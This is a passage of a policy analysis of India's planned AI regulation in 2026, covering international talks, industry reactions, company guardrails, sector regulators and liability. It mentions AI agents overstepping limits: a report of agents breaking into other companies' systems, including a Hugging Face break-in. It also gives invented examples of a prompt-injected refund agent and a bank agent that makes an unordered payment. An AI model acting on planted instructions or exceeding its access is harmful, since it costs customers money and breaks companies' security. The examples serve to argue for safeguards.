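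Aviation is also a strange example of making rules before an accident, because many of its rules followed crashes. India made collision-avoidance equipment compulsory after two airliners collided near Delhi in November 1996, killing 349 people. In Mittal's favour, governments signed the Chicago Convention before mass air travel began, so the framework came early even though many of the detailed rules came late. Roughly the same combination would suit AI, with general duties now and specific ones as evidence arrives.

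Aviation and AI also differ in what a regulator would approve. Aviation authorities examine and certify each type of aircraft for a known purpose, and the manufacturer needs further approval before making a significant change. A developer may update an AI model within weeks, and its customers may connect it to tools and give it tasks that the developer never tested. A certificate for the original model would provide little information about an agent that a bank had built on it. Certification can fail even for aircraft. American regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

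### The pace of international talks

Mittal was close to his government's stated position when he complained that the conversation about common rules was "not happening at the pace it should". Modi had already urged global AI standards at the G7 summit in France in June, according to IANS's *PM Modi urges global AI standards, child safety at G7 Summit* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that he proposed a trusted global data framework and transparent "glass box" safety rules at India's own AI summit in February.

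The obstacle was getting the countries that make the most advanced models to agree. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026) reported on 16 October that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that President Donald Trump opposed the idea of regulation and China did not. Clark was not neutral, because Anthropic was campaigning for regulation, but the American position was clear without his account. The News International reported that in September David Sacks, a presidential adviser on science and technology, had responded to Altman's and Amodei's calls to slow down by telling developers to "go ahead".

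Talks sped up after Mittal's speech. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to allow outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two countries Mittal had named, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Without those two countries, the Call cannot give him rules that apply wherever a system comes from. The promise to share alerts is still useful, because a weakness that one developer finds may exist in another's models.

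According to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. This is much closer to what Mittal wanted, but governments have not yet agreed to anything. The timetable is also demanding. The Chicago Convention took about five weeks to negotiate in late 1944, then more than two years to come into force. Even if governments met Guterres' deadline, they would finish in November 2027, after the period in which Amodei expected agents to become capable of enormous damage.

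Mittal's complaint was therefore fair in October, and the events of November addressed only a small part of it. They also exposed a tension between his two demands. If an accident could happen within a year or two, India has to make some rules of its own before there is a treaty. But if every country does that, companies will face dozens of different regimes, and governments will find it harder to agree on a common one later. MeitY could reduce this conflict by using definitions and incident reports that other countries can recognise, and by accepting foreign safety tests that meet Indian requirements. India would then have less to rewrite if countries later agreed on a treaty.

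## Sharat Sinha's case that guardrails make AI productive

Sharat Sinha, the chief executive of Airtel Business, called the planned consultation paper "a step in the right direction" in a PTI interview on 11 October, three days before Mittal spoke. Business Standard published the interview as *Guardrails key to unlocking AI gains for enterprises* (2026). Mittal warned of accidents, but Sinha talked mainly about what companies could gain from AI. He wanted regulation that would let people deploy AI safely and use it to make the country more productive, and he promised that Airtel would play "a positive and active role in that".

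PTI did not report Sinha naming any rule he wanted or responding to Vaishnaw's demand that industry take primary responsibility. His promise of an active role is vague, and could mean that Airtel will submit comments, lend engineers to a standards committee or lobby the ministry. He said the company already helped regulators bring out "specifications", so it probably hopes to influence the technical details.

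Sinha mainly argued that AI is like any other technology. He said that if a company deploys AI agents with the right guardrails, on computer systems built for the purpose, "you can get all the essential productivity gains for it". These guardrails are limits that a company sets on its own AI. Sinha also supported government regulation, which is a separate matter because a company can restrict its agents without any law, and a badly written law can create paperwork without making agents safer.

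### What Airtel Business sells

Airtel Business is the arm of Bharti Airtel that serves companies and public bodies. According to Bharti Airtel's *Directors Report*, the group offers them secure connectivity, cloud and data centre services, cybersecurity, cloud-based communication and the "internet of things", meaning networked devices such as electricity meters and vehicle trackers. It also sells Airtel Cloud, which it calls "sovereign", a term that usually means a country's own companies and laws control the data.

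Many of the customers Airtel Business wants are in regulated industries. In August 2026 it agreed to work with ITI Limited, a state-owned technology company, on cloud, AI and cybersecurity for Indian organisations, mainly in banking and the public sector, according to ANI's *Airtel Business, ITI Limited Join Forces for Digital Transformation* (2026). A bank has to satisfy its regulator that its suppliers are safe, so a supplier can use compliance as a selling point. Telecompaper's *Airtel launches IQ Gateway business communications platform* describes Airtel's product for managing a company's text messages, WhatsApp and calls in one place as compliant with India's data-protection law.

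Airtel supplies much of what other companies need to run AI, and Sinha said it was also a heavy user of AI.

### An AI agent that handles refunds

An invented example shows how guardrails work inside a company. Suppose an online retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day and its staff spend six minutes on each, or 100 hours a day. The retailer gives the job to an AI agent that reads each customer's message, looks up the order and pays the refund.

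With no limits on the agent, the retailer saves all 100 hours but takes some serious risks. A fraudster could hide an instruction in a complaint that tricks the agent into paying his own account. The agent could refund ₹60,000 for a laptop that the customer never sent back. It could also misread the returns policy and refund a ₹500 delivery charge on hundreds of orders that do not qualify. The retailer adds four guardrails:

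| Guardrail | What it costs | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access: the agent sees only that customer's order and can pay only the original card or account | 2 staff hours a day, for 20 customers whose card or account has closed | Payments to a fraudster's account and leaks of other customers' details |
| Spending cap: the agent cannot pay more than ₹2,000 by itself | A longer wait for about 100 customers a day | Large payments that nobody has checked |
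| Human approval above the cap | 5 staff hours a day, at three minutes a request | The mistaken ₹60,000 refund, if the reviewer spots it |
| Log of what the agent read, decided and paid | 1 hour 40 minutes a day, to check 50 entries | Small mistakes that continue for weeks |

Together these measures take 8 hours and 40 minutes of staff time a day, so the retailer saves about 91 hours instead of 100. At ₹300 an hour, that staff time costs about ₹950,000 a year.

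The log alone could justify that expense. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds the ₹500 delivery charge on 200 orders a day. The retailer loses ₹100,000 a day, and no reviewer sees the payments because each one is below the cap. But a random sample of 50 log entries would contain about ten of these mistakes, so staff would probably notice on the first day. Without the log, the retailer might not find out until it closed its accounts after 30 days, having lost ₹3 million. Preventing one such loss every three years would be enough for the guardrails to cover their cost.

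Guardrails could also make a company willing to use an agent at all. A manager who would never let an unrestricted agent spend the company's money might accept one that can pay only ₹2,000 at a time. In that case, the whole gain of 91 hours comes from the guardrails, because without them staff would still be doing all the work. This is probably the best reading of Sinha's argument.

Sinha's case depends heavily on companies choosing the "right" guardrails, though. If the retailer required approval for every refund, its staff would spend 50 hours a day on reviews and it would lose half the saving. Reviewers who approve hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them properly. Guardrails don't make an agent better at its job, either. If it refuses refunds to honest customers, the access limits and the cap don't help them, and the log helps only if staff check refusals as well as payments.

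### Evidence on company guardrails

The best Indian data come from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, which surveyed financial companies in the first half of 2025. In one survey of 76 banks, other lenders and technology companies, two-thirds were exploring some use of generative AI, but mostly in limited experiments such as chatbots for their own staff. RBI officials also spoke to technology chiefs at 55 of these companies and found them reluctant to use generative AI in financial services for customers. The executives worried about sensitive data, bias and outputs they could not explain.

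So fear of harm holds back some uses of AI, and Sinha's argument depends on that. But the executives did not say that an approval step or a log would have changed their minds, and neither safeguard would make a model's reasoning easier to explain.

The RBI's larger survey covered 612 institutions with close to 90 per cent of the sector's assets. Only 127, or 20.8 per cent, were using or developing AI. Of these, 28 per cent kept a human involved in the AI's decisions, 18 per cent maintained audit logs and 14 per cent monitored performance in real time. Most therefore had neither the approval step nor the log in the refund example. Many of their systems were simple and followed fixed rules, so they may have needed these safeguards less. The RBI did not report whether institutions with logs gained more from AI than those without.

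ServiceNow, an American software company, came closer to such a comparison in a survey of 4,500 senior leaders, 350 of them in India. The Pioneer's *Only 22% Indian firms have AI governance* (2026) reported that 54 per cent of the Indian organisations were deploying AI agents but only 22 per cent had AI governance frameworks, so at least 32 per cent were deploying agents without one. India scored 55 out of 100 on AI governance. A leading group of Asia-Pacific companies scored 78 and reportedly earned a 149 per cent return on their AI spending.

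That result fits Sinha's argument but only weakly supports it. Well-run or wealthier companies may be better at both governance and profiting from AI. The survey also relied on executives' accounts of their own organisations, and ServiceNow sells software for managing AI.

A survey of small and medium-sized firms gives some support to Sinha's condition about computer systems. The Confederation of Indian Industry and the Indian School of Business found that 65.8 per cent of the firms they surveyed used AI tools, but only 21 per cent had customised software or a system for managing operations such as orders and stock, according to Business Standard's *Two-thirds of MSMEs use AI tools, but only 21% deploy biz software* (2026). A shop that keeps its orders in a notebook can ask a chatbot to draft a reply to a customer, but it cannot give an agent limited access to its order records because it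 has no system in which to set the limit.

Estimates of the gains vary widely. Business Today's *AI could deliver double digit productivity gains* (2026) reported that the investment bank Morgan Stanley put average net productivity gains across industries at 8.2 to 12.3 per cent. Three months later Sanjeev Krishan, who chairs the consultancy PwC in India, said over 80 per cent of Indian firms had yet to see gains, according to Business Standard's *Over 80% Indian firms yet to see AI gains* (2026). Neither figure separates companies with good guardrails from the rest.

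Timing makes such comparisons harder. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) cites research by McElheran and colleagues showing that AI can lower a firm's productivity before raising it. A company that introduced an agent and its guardrails together might blame the guardrails for a poor first year that it would have had without them.

None of these studies compares similar companies with and without guardrails, so none tests Sinha's claim directly. The refund example shows that the claim is plausible for tasks where mistakes cost money and a person can check for them quickly. It would be less plausible for summarising internal meetings, where mistakes usually do little harm.

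### Evidence on government rules

Regulation could raise productivity if companies avoid AI because they do not know what the law allows. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), based on interviews with professionals in several fields, found some evidence of this. One participant said that laws "have still not evolved" to deal with decisions involving AI. Another, who worked in law, said people often saw adopting AI tools as "at your own peril". Participants were more optimistic about AI where little could go wrong.

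But they were worried about liability as well as uncertainty, and a new law might reduce only the uncertainty. Clear rules increase adoption only if companies can accept them. If the law clearly required a company to pay for every mistake its agent makes, a cautious manager might still decide not to use an agent.

Legal uncertainty is one of several obstacles to adopting AI. Financial companies mentioned the law to the RBI, but they also said that they lacked skilled staff, good data and computing power, and that AI was expensive. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which Vaishnaw was launching when he announced the consultation paper, found that firms' main reasons for not adopting AI were lack of knowledge and high costs. It also listed legal and ethical concerns, and the lack of frameworks for managing them, among the key barriers. A good law could help with those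 concerns, but it would not supply skilled staff or make computing cheaper.

The RBI has the best evidence that some Indian companies want rules. It reported that 85 per cent of respondents to its smaller survey, which covered 76 companies, saw a need for a regulatory framework. It gave their number as 68, which would be 89 per cent, but either figure is a large majority. In interviews, companies suggested guidance on matters such as data privacy, bias, outside language models and cross-border data, with requirements proportionate to the risk. The RBI could provide much of this without a general AI law. The companies were stating a preference, so their answers do not show that they would use more AI once they had the rules.

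ServiceNow's survey points to the opposite danger, since 55 per cent of its Indian respondents named regulatory and compliance complexity as a concern. These findings are compatible, because a bank may want one clear answer about whether it can send customer data to a foreign model and still dread filing reports with three different regulators.

National figures on adoption and investment do not settle the matter either. Basu (2026), in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*, reported these results from the World Bank:

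| Measure | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 23.4% | 42.7% |
| Firms that pay for AI software or subscriptions | 3.5% | 23.1% |
| Score on the World Bank's AI Adoption Index | 0.27 | 0.85 |

The share of Indian firms using AI is much lower here than in the survey of small firms, probably because the two surveys had different questions and covered different companies. The United States is far ahead on all three measures even though its president opposes AI regulation, so companies evidently do not need a strong national AI law before adopting AI. But American firms also have more money and easier access to skilled staff, and the comparison cannot show what a law would do in India.

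Private investment in AI in India rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $4.1 billion in 2025, when the country had no AI law, so investors were not waiting for one. The totals don't show whether they would have invested more if the rules had been clearer, or less if they had expected strict ones.

The World Bank favoured a lighter approach than the law Vaishnaw later called for. The foreword to its report recommended encouraging industry to develop voluntary standards, and NDTV reported that the bank advised countries to apply existing laws to harms where necessary. Sinha's request for regulation that "enables" is vague enough to fit that approach too.

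A direct test would need a rule that covered some companies and not others. For example, if the RBI required audit logs only at lenders above a certain size, researchers could compare lenders just above and just below the threshold before and after the rule. None of the studies described here makes such a comparison. For now, the claim that government rules would make Indian companies more productive has less support than the claim about a company's own guardrails, which follows from simple arithmetic in some cases.

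### Airtel's commercial interest

Sinha told PTI that AI adoption would increase demand for digital infrastructure, in which he included guardrails, cloud services, data centres, connectivity and cybersecurity. He expected cloud and cybersecurity to be among Airtel's growth businesses over the next three years, so he was recommending something his company hopes to sell.

In July 2026 Mittal named data centres and cloud, along with financial services, as the group's main sources of growth beyond connectivity, according to ANI's *Airtel Bets on Fintech, Cloud & Data Centres for Growth* (2026). Nxtra, the group's data centre company, was raising $1 billion. It plans to build one gigawatt of capacity, measured by the electrical power its data centres can use, over roughly four years. Two days before Sinha's interview appeared, Bharti Airtel's chief executive, Shashwat Sharma, said in Business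 Standard's *Must have tariff hikes at the right time* (2026) that "we sell the full stack", meaning everything from the data centre up to the applications.

So far this is more a bet on future income than a major source of it. On an earnings call published by AlphaStreet, the company said it had won 24 cloud deals by the end of its financial year and that its new businesses were "still in early days". The group's revenue was ₹609 billion in the September 2026 quarter, according to Prokerala's *Bharti Airtel Q2 profit rises 31 pc to Rs 8,888 crore* (2026), and the 24 deals are unlikely to account for much of that.

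A law requiring companies to secure their AI systems could help Airtel sell more cybersecurity, and one requiring them to keep sensitive data in India could make its domestic cloud more attractive. But Airtel would also have to follow any rules on using AI, and strict ones could slow the adoption that it expects to fill its data centres. It therefore has an interest in rules that make customers confident enough to buy AI without making AI hard to use, which is very close to what Sinha asked for.

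His support is therefore weak evidence that the plan is good for Indian business, because he would have had reason to welcome it either way. The same caution applies to his statements about Airtel's results. He called the company a heavy user of AI, but PTI reported no figures for what it had gained. Rediff's *Airtel Business CEO Discusses AI Regulation And Productivity Gains* (2026) added Airtel's claim that fraud on its networks had fallen dramatically since it launched a spam-prevention tool a little over a year earlier. That may well be true, but it concerns fraud against phone users, not productivity.

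None of this refutes his argument. A spending cap limits a retailer's losses even if the person recommending it sells cloud services, and anyone can check the reasoning without trusting Sinha. The retailer could also set up all four guardrails without buying anything from Airtel.

His interest will matter more when MeitY asks for comments on specific rules. Airtel might ask for logs and approval limits that any competent supplier could provide, which would fit the case Sinha made in October. If it instead asked for security certificates that only the largest Indian cloud companies could afford, its customers would have fewer suppliers and probably pay more, which would make AI less productive for them.

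## What other companies and trade bodies said

Mittal and Sinha gave the best-reported reactions to the plan, but both are leaders of the Airtel group, which is not known for building frontier models, the most capable AI systems. A company that trains models or a start-up with ten employees could have quite different reasons to welcome or fear a new law.

Other Indian companies and trade bodies said little about the plan in public. News searches found no comment between 8 October and 6 December 2026 from Nasscom, the software industry's main association, the Confederation of Indian Industry, or Reliance Jio, Airtel's largest rival. Their silence doesn't show whether they supported or opposed the plan. Trade bodies usually consult their members before responding to a published text, and MeitY had not published one. They may also have talked to officials privately, since Vaishnaw said in June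 that discussions with industry were under way.

Several companies and trade bodies did talk about AI regulation around this time, or had taken formal positions on it in the previous year. Their statements show what they are likely to argue about once the government publishes the paper.

### After the announcement

Sandip Patel, who runs IBM in India and South Asia, came closest to commenting on the plan. He said on 13 October that India was taking a very smart approach by regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment, and that he expected this balance to continue for a while. IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026) mentioned the consultation paper as background, but none of Patel's quoted words concern it. He was praising India's existing approach, which did not include an AI law.

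Patel also called AI governance critical, meaning the controls a company puts on its own AI, such as checking where its data came from and whether it can explain a model's results. IBM sells software for this, and Patel said that Infosys, one of India's largest IT services companies, had given up building its own and adopted IBM's. If IBM's account is right, at least one big Indian firm was buying such controls without waiting for a law, though that doesn't show whether Infosys wants one.

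On 30 October the Data Security Council of India, an industry body that Nasscom set up, published a guide to liability for AI agents. It covers how existing legal doctrines apply when a company combines agents from several suppliers, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). The council called it a live discussion paper and asked companies for comments. The guide is compatible with Vaishnaw's statement a week earlier that India needed a new law, because companies are deploying agents now and need to know their liability under current law, whatever Parliament does later.

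IANS's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026) reported that Nasscom asked the government in November to use the next budget to fund a three-year scheme to help companies develop and sell AI services and retrain their staff, and a cybersecurity programme for small firms. MeitY would design the first scheme with the finance ministry. Nasscom would therefore be asking MeitY for support while commenting on its rules, much like the companies that hope to sell AI systems to the government.

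### The Nasscom chairman's call for binding rules

Four days before Vaishnaw's announcement, Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs Nasscom and heads the Indian AI company Fractal, told PTI that India should not simply replicate the White House Accord on Superintelligence. President Trump signed that voluntary pact on 29 September with executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards.

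"Voluntary, self-regulatory approaches are necessary but woefully insufficient," he said, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). He wanted binding rules in India, including on transparency. He argued that companies are giving AI models more access to their systems and more freedom to make decisions, so safety has to stay ahead of capability.

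This differs greatly from what Nasscom had said eleven months earlier. MeitY released its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025 with the statement that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. Nasscom called this "a near-verbatim reflection of our position" (Lokmat Times, *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control*) and praised the Guidelines' use of voluntary measures (Devdiscourse, *Nasscom Applauds India's AI Governance Guidelines for Innovation-Centric Approach*). In June 2026, after a meeting it held with a United Nations human rights project, Nasscom was still speaking in general terms, saying that the next phase of governance "must be rooted in practical implementation" (IANS, *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance*, 2026).

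The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Binding rules need not come in one AI law, since MeitY and regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India can already issue some. Nasscom had also accepted only that a law was unnecessary "at this stage", before the reports of agents breaking into other companies' systems. But "woefully insufficient" is hard to reconcile with the association's earlier enthusiasm for voluntary measures. Velamakanni had probably either changed his mind about those measures or never shared the enthusiasm. It is unknown whether Nasscom's members now share his view, since he was speaking to a reporter and not presenting a formal submission.

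Velamakanni supported his case with pharmaceuticals and aviation, where he said strong and technically competent regulators had improved safety and public trust without stopping innovation. Mittal also used aviation as an example ten days later, but he chose it because its rules cross borders, whereas Velamakanni was interested in the quality of the regulator. Pharmaceuticals are a mixed example in India. The law already required drug makers to hold licences and undergo inspections, yet contaminated cough syrup killed at least 20 children in Madhya Pradesh in the autumn of 2025. The checks failed, so Velamakanni's argument depends heavily on regulators being "technically competent".

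Ganesh Gopalan, co-founder and head of the Indian voice-AI company Gnani.ai, told PTI that any framework must treat global frontier models and Indian ones alike because their makers compete for the same customers. He has an obvious interest in this, but he is right about the danger. A law that applied in practice only to companies with offices and staff in India would raise their costs and let foreign rivals outside its reach undercut them.

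Identical rules could still hurt Gnani.ai, because a large American developer can spread the cost of a safety test over far more customers. If the law instead applied its strictest duties only to the most powerful models, most Indian developers would be exempt from them. That would not be a level playing field either, though Indian founders might object to it less.

Amit Khanna, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, told PTI that AI should work reliably across India's languages and cultures, which is a reason for India to have its own requirements. A developer may have tested its chatbot thoroughly in English but hardly at all in Bhojpuri, and a foreign safety certificate would not show the difference. India could still accept foreign tests for English and ask for tests only in the missing languages.

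### The case for existing law and voluntary standards

Nasscom's 2025 position is still the fullest statement of the case against a general AI law. According to CIO Insider, Nasscom wanted the government to use current laws, identify real gaps and make specific amendments before considering anything broader. The arguments for that order concern costs, definitions and regulators' existing powers.

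Cost was a main concern when MeitY proposed its labelling rules for AI-generated content. BABL AI's *India’s Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules* (2025) reports that Nasscom and BSA, an American trade group for software companies, asked for more flexibility, and that the industry warned that overly prescriptive rules could slow innovation and burden smaller firms.

The burden on small firms comes from costs that are the same for companies of any size. If a hypothetical law required every company offering an AI product to pay ₹3 million a year for an outside audit, a start-up with revenue of ₹30 million would spend 10 per cent of it on the audit, while a company with revenue of ₹30 billion would spend 0.01 per cent and barely notice. The start-up might have to give up an engineer or two, and some founders would never start a company.

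It would make more sense for lawmakers to exempt low-risk products than small companies, because the harm an AI product does has little to do with the size of its maker. Ten people can run a chatbot with a million users. A start-up whose software drafts advertisements would then pay nothing, while one whose software decides on loans would pay for the audit. Someone would have to decide which products are risky, and founders whose products are near the line would need a lawyer to tell them whether they are exempt.

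The comparison also depends on what the start-up already pays without a new law. Indian rules for banking, telecoms and insurance already require companies to put audit rights, incident reporting and limits on subcontracting into their supplier contracts, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). If the start-up sells the same agent to a bank, an insurer and a telecom operator, and each makes it pay for a separate ₹1.5 million audit every year, it would spend ₹4.5 million a year without any AI law. A law that made all three customers accept a single ₹3 million audit would save it ₹1.5 million. If the law instead required that audit on top of the other three, the start-up would pay ₹7.5 million. Small firms therefore have good reason to ask which existing requirements a new law would replace.

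The draft labelling rules also illustrate the worry about writing detailed definitions early. MeitY published the draft on 22 October 2025, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Visuals would have needed a marker covering at least 10 per cent of the display, and audio a disclaimer for the first 10 per cent of its length. The disclaimer would have lasted six minutes in an hour-long podcast made with a synthetic voice, but only one second in a ten-second voice message, which is too short to say much.

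The final rules of 10 February 2026 dropped the fixed percentages and kept the duty to label. So the industry's objection was sound, and MeitY corrected the draft in less than four months. That supports consulting companies before making rules more than it supports having no new law. An Act could set only a general duty and leave the technical details to the ministry's rules, though that would give officials a lot of discretion.

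### What sector regulators can already do

Supporters of existing law can point to regulators that were acting while MeitY's paper was late. By 30 October the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) had proposed AI duties for telecom companies, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). The companies would have to adopt risk-based policies, approve AI systems before using them and report serious incidents. TRAI asked for comments by 27 November. Its proposal probably covers Airtel, so even before Parliament sees a bill, Mittal's company could face rules similar to those he asked for.

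Financial regulators have been active too. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described a move in the financial sector towards managing the risks of an AI model from development to retirement. It also reported that India's consumer protection authority had fined two companies in June 2026 for manipulative website design, such as slipping extra items into a customer's basket. That case was not about AI, but the authority could use similar powers against companies whose chatbots trick people into buying things. However, the fines were so small that a large company could treat similar ones as a cost of doing business.

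These powers cover some AI systems much better than others:

| AI system | Who can already act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's loan-scoring model | The Reserve Bank of India | Direct control over an outside developer, which the bank mostly has to manage by contract |
| An agent that runs part of a telecom network | TRAI, if its proposal takes effect | Final rules |
| A companion chatbot for the public | The consumer authority, if the seller misleads users | A general duty to test the chatbot before release |
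| A model that anyone can download | The police, after someone uses it for a crime | Any regulator clearly responsible for the model |

The argument for relying on sector regulators is convincing for the bank and the telecom network, where officials already supervise the company. It does not work for the companion chatbot, because no sector regulator is obviously responsible for the "psychological disorders" on Vaishnaw's list.

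Existing law can also leave companies uncertain where it does apply. According to IMA India's *Rules of an unruly game*, Nasscom and the Internet and Mobile Association of India, which represents online businesses, had both pointed out that the data-protection law does not explain how a person's consent applies if their data is later used to train a model. They made this point in an earlier submission, before the October plan. A company that collected customers' messages to handle complaints, for example, cannot be sure whether it may train a chatbot on them. The government could fix the problem with an amendment or official guidance, which fits Nasscom's preferred order of work.

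### The reply from supporters of new rules

Some calls for new AI rules came before the October 2026 plan. Carnegie India (2024) described a report by a member of the prime minister's economic advisory council that called for "proactive regulatory intervention" in AI. The report treated AI as a complex adaptive system, meaning one whose parts keep adjusting to each other, which makes the behaviour of the whole hard to predict from the parts. Its call for early action resembles Mittal's. Another official involved in AI policy thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.

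The government preferred voluntary commitments at that time. CeRAI, the centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, said that an expert committee convened by MeitY had recommended them, while civil society organisations questioned whether self-regulation worked.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that companies would keep voluntary commitments. If two companies sell similar agents and one spends an extra month testing for safety, customers who cannot see the difference may buy from the company that finished first. The next year, neither will spend the extra month. A binding rule removes this disadvantage because both companies have to do the testing. Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told PTI that an Indian commitment should include testing before deployment, independent audits, reports of serious problems and named people responsible for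 risks. Firms under pressure are most likely to drop these promises because they all cost money or embarrass the company.

Customers can sometimes solve this problem themselves. A bank has the staff to read test results and can refuse to buy an AI agent until it sees them. But a person whose face appears in a deepfake can't demand a test, because they never bought anything from the company whose software made it. Voluntary standards should therefore work better when a failure would hurt a well-informed buyer than when it would hurt a stranger.

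Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman called for AI safeguards at a financial technology conference on 11 September, a month before the plan. She said that unless they came quickly, society at large would have to deal with AI that went rogue, which she called "an unsustainable distribution of risk", according to The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026). She wanted higher-risk uses to get more scrutiny before deployment and throughout their life. Existing regulators and company boards could do much of what she asked for, so her remarks support stricter oversight more than a particular law.

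The two camps therefore disagree less than the phrase "new law or existing law" suggests. Velamakanni wanted binding rules, and Nasscom's 2025 position allowed for amendments where existing law falls short. Existing law has real gaps on the companion chatbot and the downloadable model, and voluntary standards alone seem unlikely to close them. A short law aimed at such gaps would be easier to justify than one that also gave banks a second set of duties. If the consultation paper included the results of the legal review that MeitY's Guidelines recommended, companies could debate specific gaps.

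### Global companies that sell AI in India

Senior figures at Google and Microsoft also spoke about controlling AI in the weeks before the announcement, but they were not responding to the Indian plan.

James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president for research, technology and society, said in a Bloomberg interview that AI was too important not to regulate. Kanchwala (2026) reported this in *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* on 5 October, three days before Vaishnaw spoke. Manyika said oversight was a job for industry, government and society together, and that capability "should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities". Google has held this general view since at least 2020, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used almost the same phrase in a newspaper article.

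The phrase leaves unclear which rules Google would accept. Pichai had signed the White House accord a few days before the report of Manyika's interview, and called the step "historic and consequential". IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) noted that the accord created no legally enforceable standards and no government regulator. Trump said of it, "It's all self-regulating." Google can consistently support both the accord and regulation, but Velamakanni considered this kind of arrangement insufficient for India.

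In mid-September, after Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for a slowdown, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on X that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control, according to The Hitavada's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026). He also said companies should not depend on a single AI provider, and wanted both closed and open-source models to thrive. This advice suits Microsoft's business, which sells access to models from several developers. His reported remarks did not include a call for a law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went much further in October, but he was talking about global rules.

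BSA's submission on the labelling draft is a better guide to what such companies want from India. BSA, whose members include Microsoft and IBM, was responding to an actual Indian proposal. BABL AI reported that BSA and Nasscom asked India to align its approach with other countries' rules. For a company that sells the same product in fifty countries, a separate Indian label or test means extra engineering work, even when the requirement is mild. An Indian start-up that sells only at home saves no work through such alignment, and might prefer a simple local rule to a complicated international one.

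## Who would answer for harm caused by an AI system

Mittal and Sinha both backed safeguards on AI, but PTI did not report either of them saying who should pay when a safeguard fails. Vaishnaw wants industry to take primary responsibility. Companies that agree with him in general may disagree with him and with each other once he proposes who must compensate victims.

### The difference between a duty and liability

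A duty to prevent harm requires a company to act beforehand, such as by testing an AI agent or having a person approve its large payments. A regulator can enforce a duty before anyone gets hurt, and any fine usually goes to the government. Liability means a company has to compensate the victim afterwards. A company that skips a required test breaks its duty even if its agent never makes a mistake. Under strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, a company that ran every test still has to pay for any harm its agent causes.

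Some people see liability as a substitute for supervision. Hindustan Times' *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI* (2026), an opinion article published the day before Vaishnaw's announcement, argued that holding AI's makers liable, as in other industries, was the best way to deal with the expense of supervising it. The appeal is that a company that has to pay for harm will look for the cheapest precautions itself, so officials don't have to guess what they are.

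Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agreed that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objected to using this as an argument against regulation. He is right, because liability deters a company only if victims can find out who harmed them, can afford to sue and can expect the company to have the money to compensate them. Even finding out who is responsible can be hard. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cited a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

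### A payment the customer never ordered

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A small Indian bank uses an AI agent to answer customers and make payments. The bank built the agent on an American developer's model and runs it on an Indian company's cloud. A customer asks how long sending ₹1 million (10 lakh rupees) to a builder she is thinking of hiring would take. The agent treats her question as an instruction and pays him immediately. He spends the money and disappears.

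Both the developer and the lender contributed to the loss. The developer had seen in its tests that the model sometimes mistook questions for orders, but had not told the companies using it. The lender let the agent make large payments without asking customers to confirm them. The cloud provider ran the software as promised.

### What the customer could claim today

The customer has a strong claim against the bank. A bank deposit is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and a payment she never ordered does not reduce it. The Supreme Court applied this principle to forged cheques in 1987, and it should also apply when software makes the mistake.

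A committee set up by the RBI to study AI in finance took a similar view. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025), one of the committee's principles was that companies deploying AI should be accountable for the system's decisions, however autonomous it is. CoinGeek reported that the committee wanted supervisors to be lenient about isolated or first-time errors at companies with good safeguards, but that the companies would still answer for customers' losses. So the RBI might not penalise the lender, but the lender would still owe the customer her ₹1 million.

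If the lender refused to pay, she could go to a consumer commission under India's *Consumer Protection Act, 2019*. The Act treats banking as a service, and negligence that causes a customer loss as a "deficiency" in it. She would have two years to complain. However, the Act does not protect people who use a service for a commercial purpose, and it does not cover free services, so it would exclude many chatbots.

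*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected a defence similar to one the lender might raise, that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. The ruling does not bind Indian courts, and it offers little guidance on dividing a loss between a developer and a separate deployer, because Google supplied the summaries in its own search engine.

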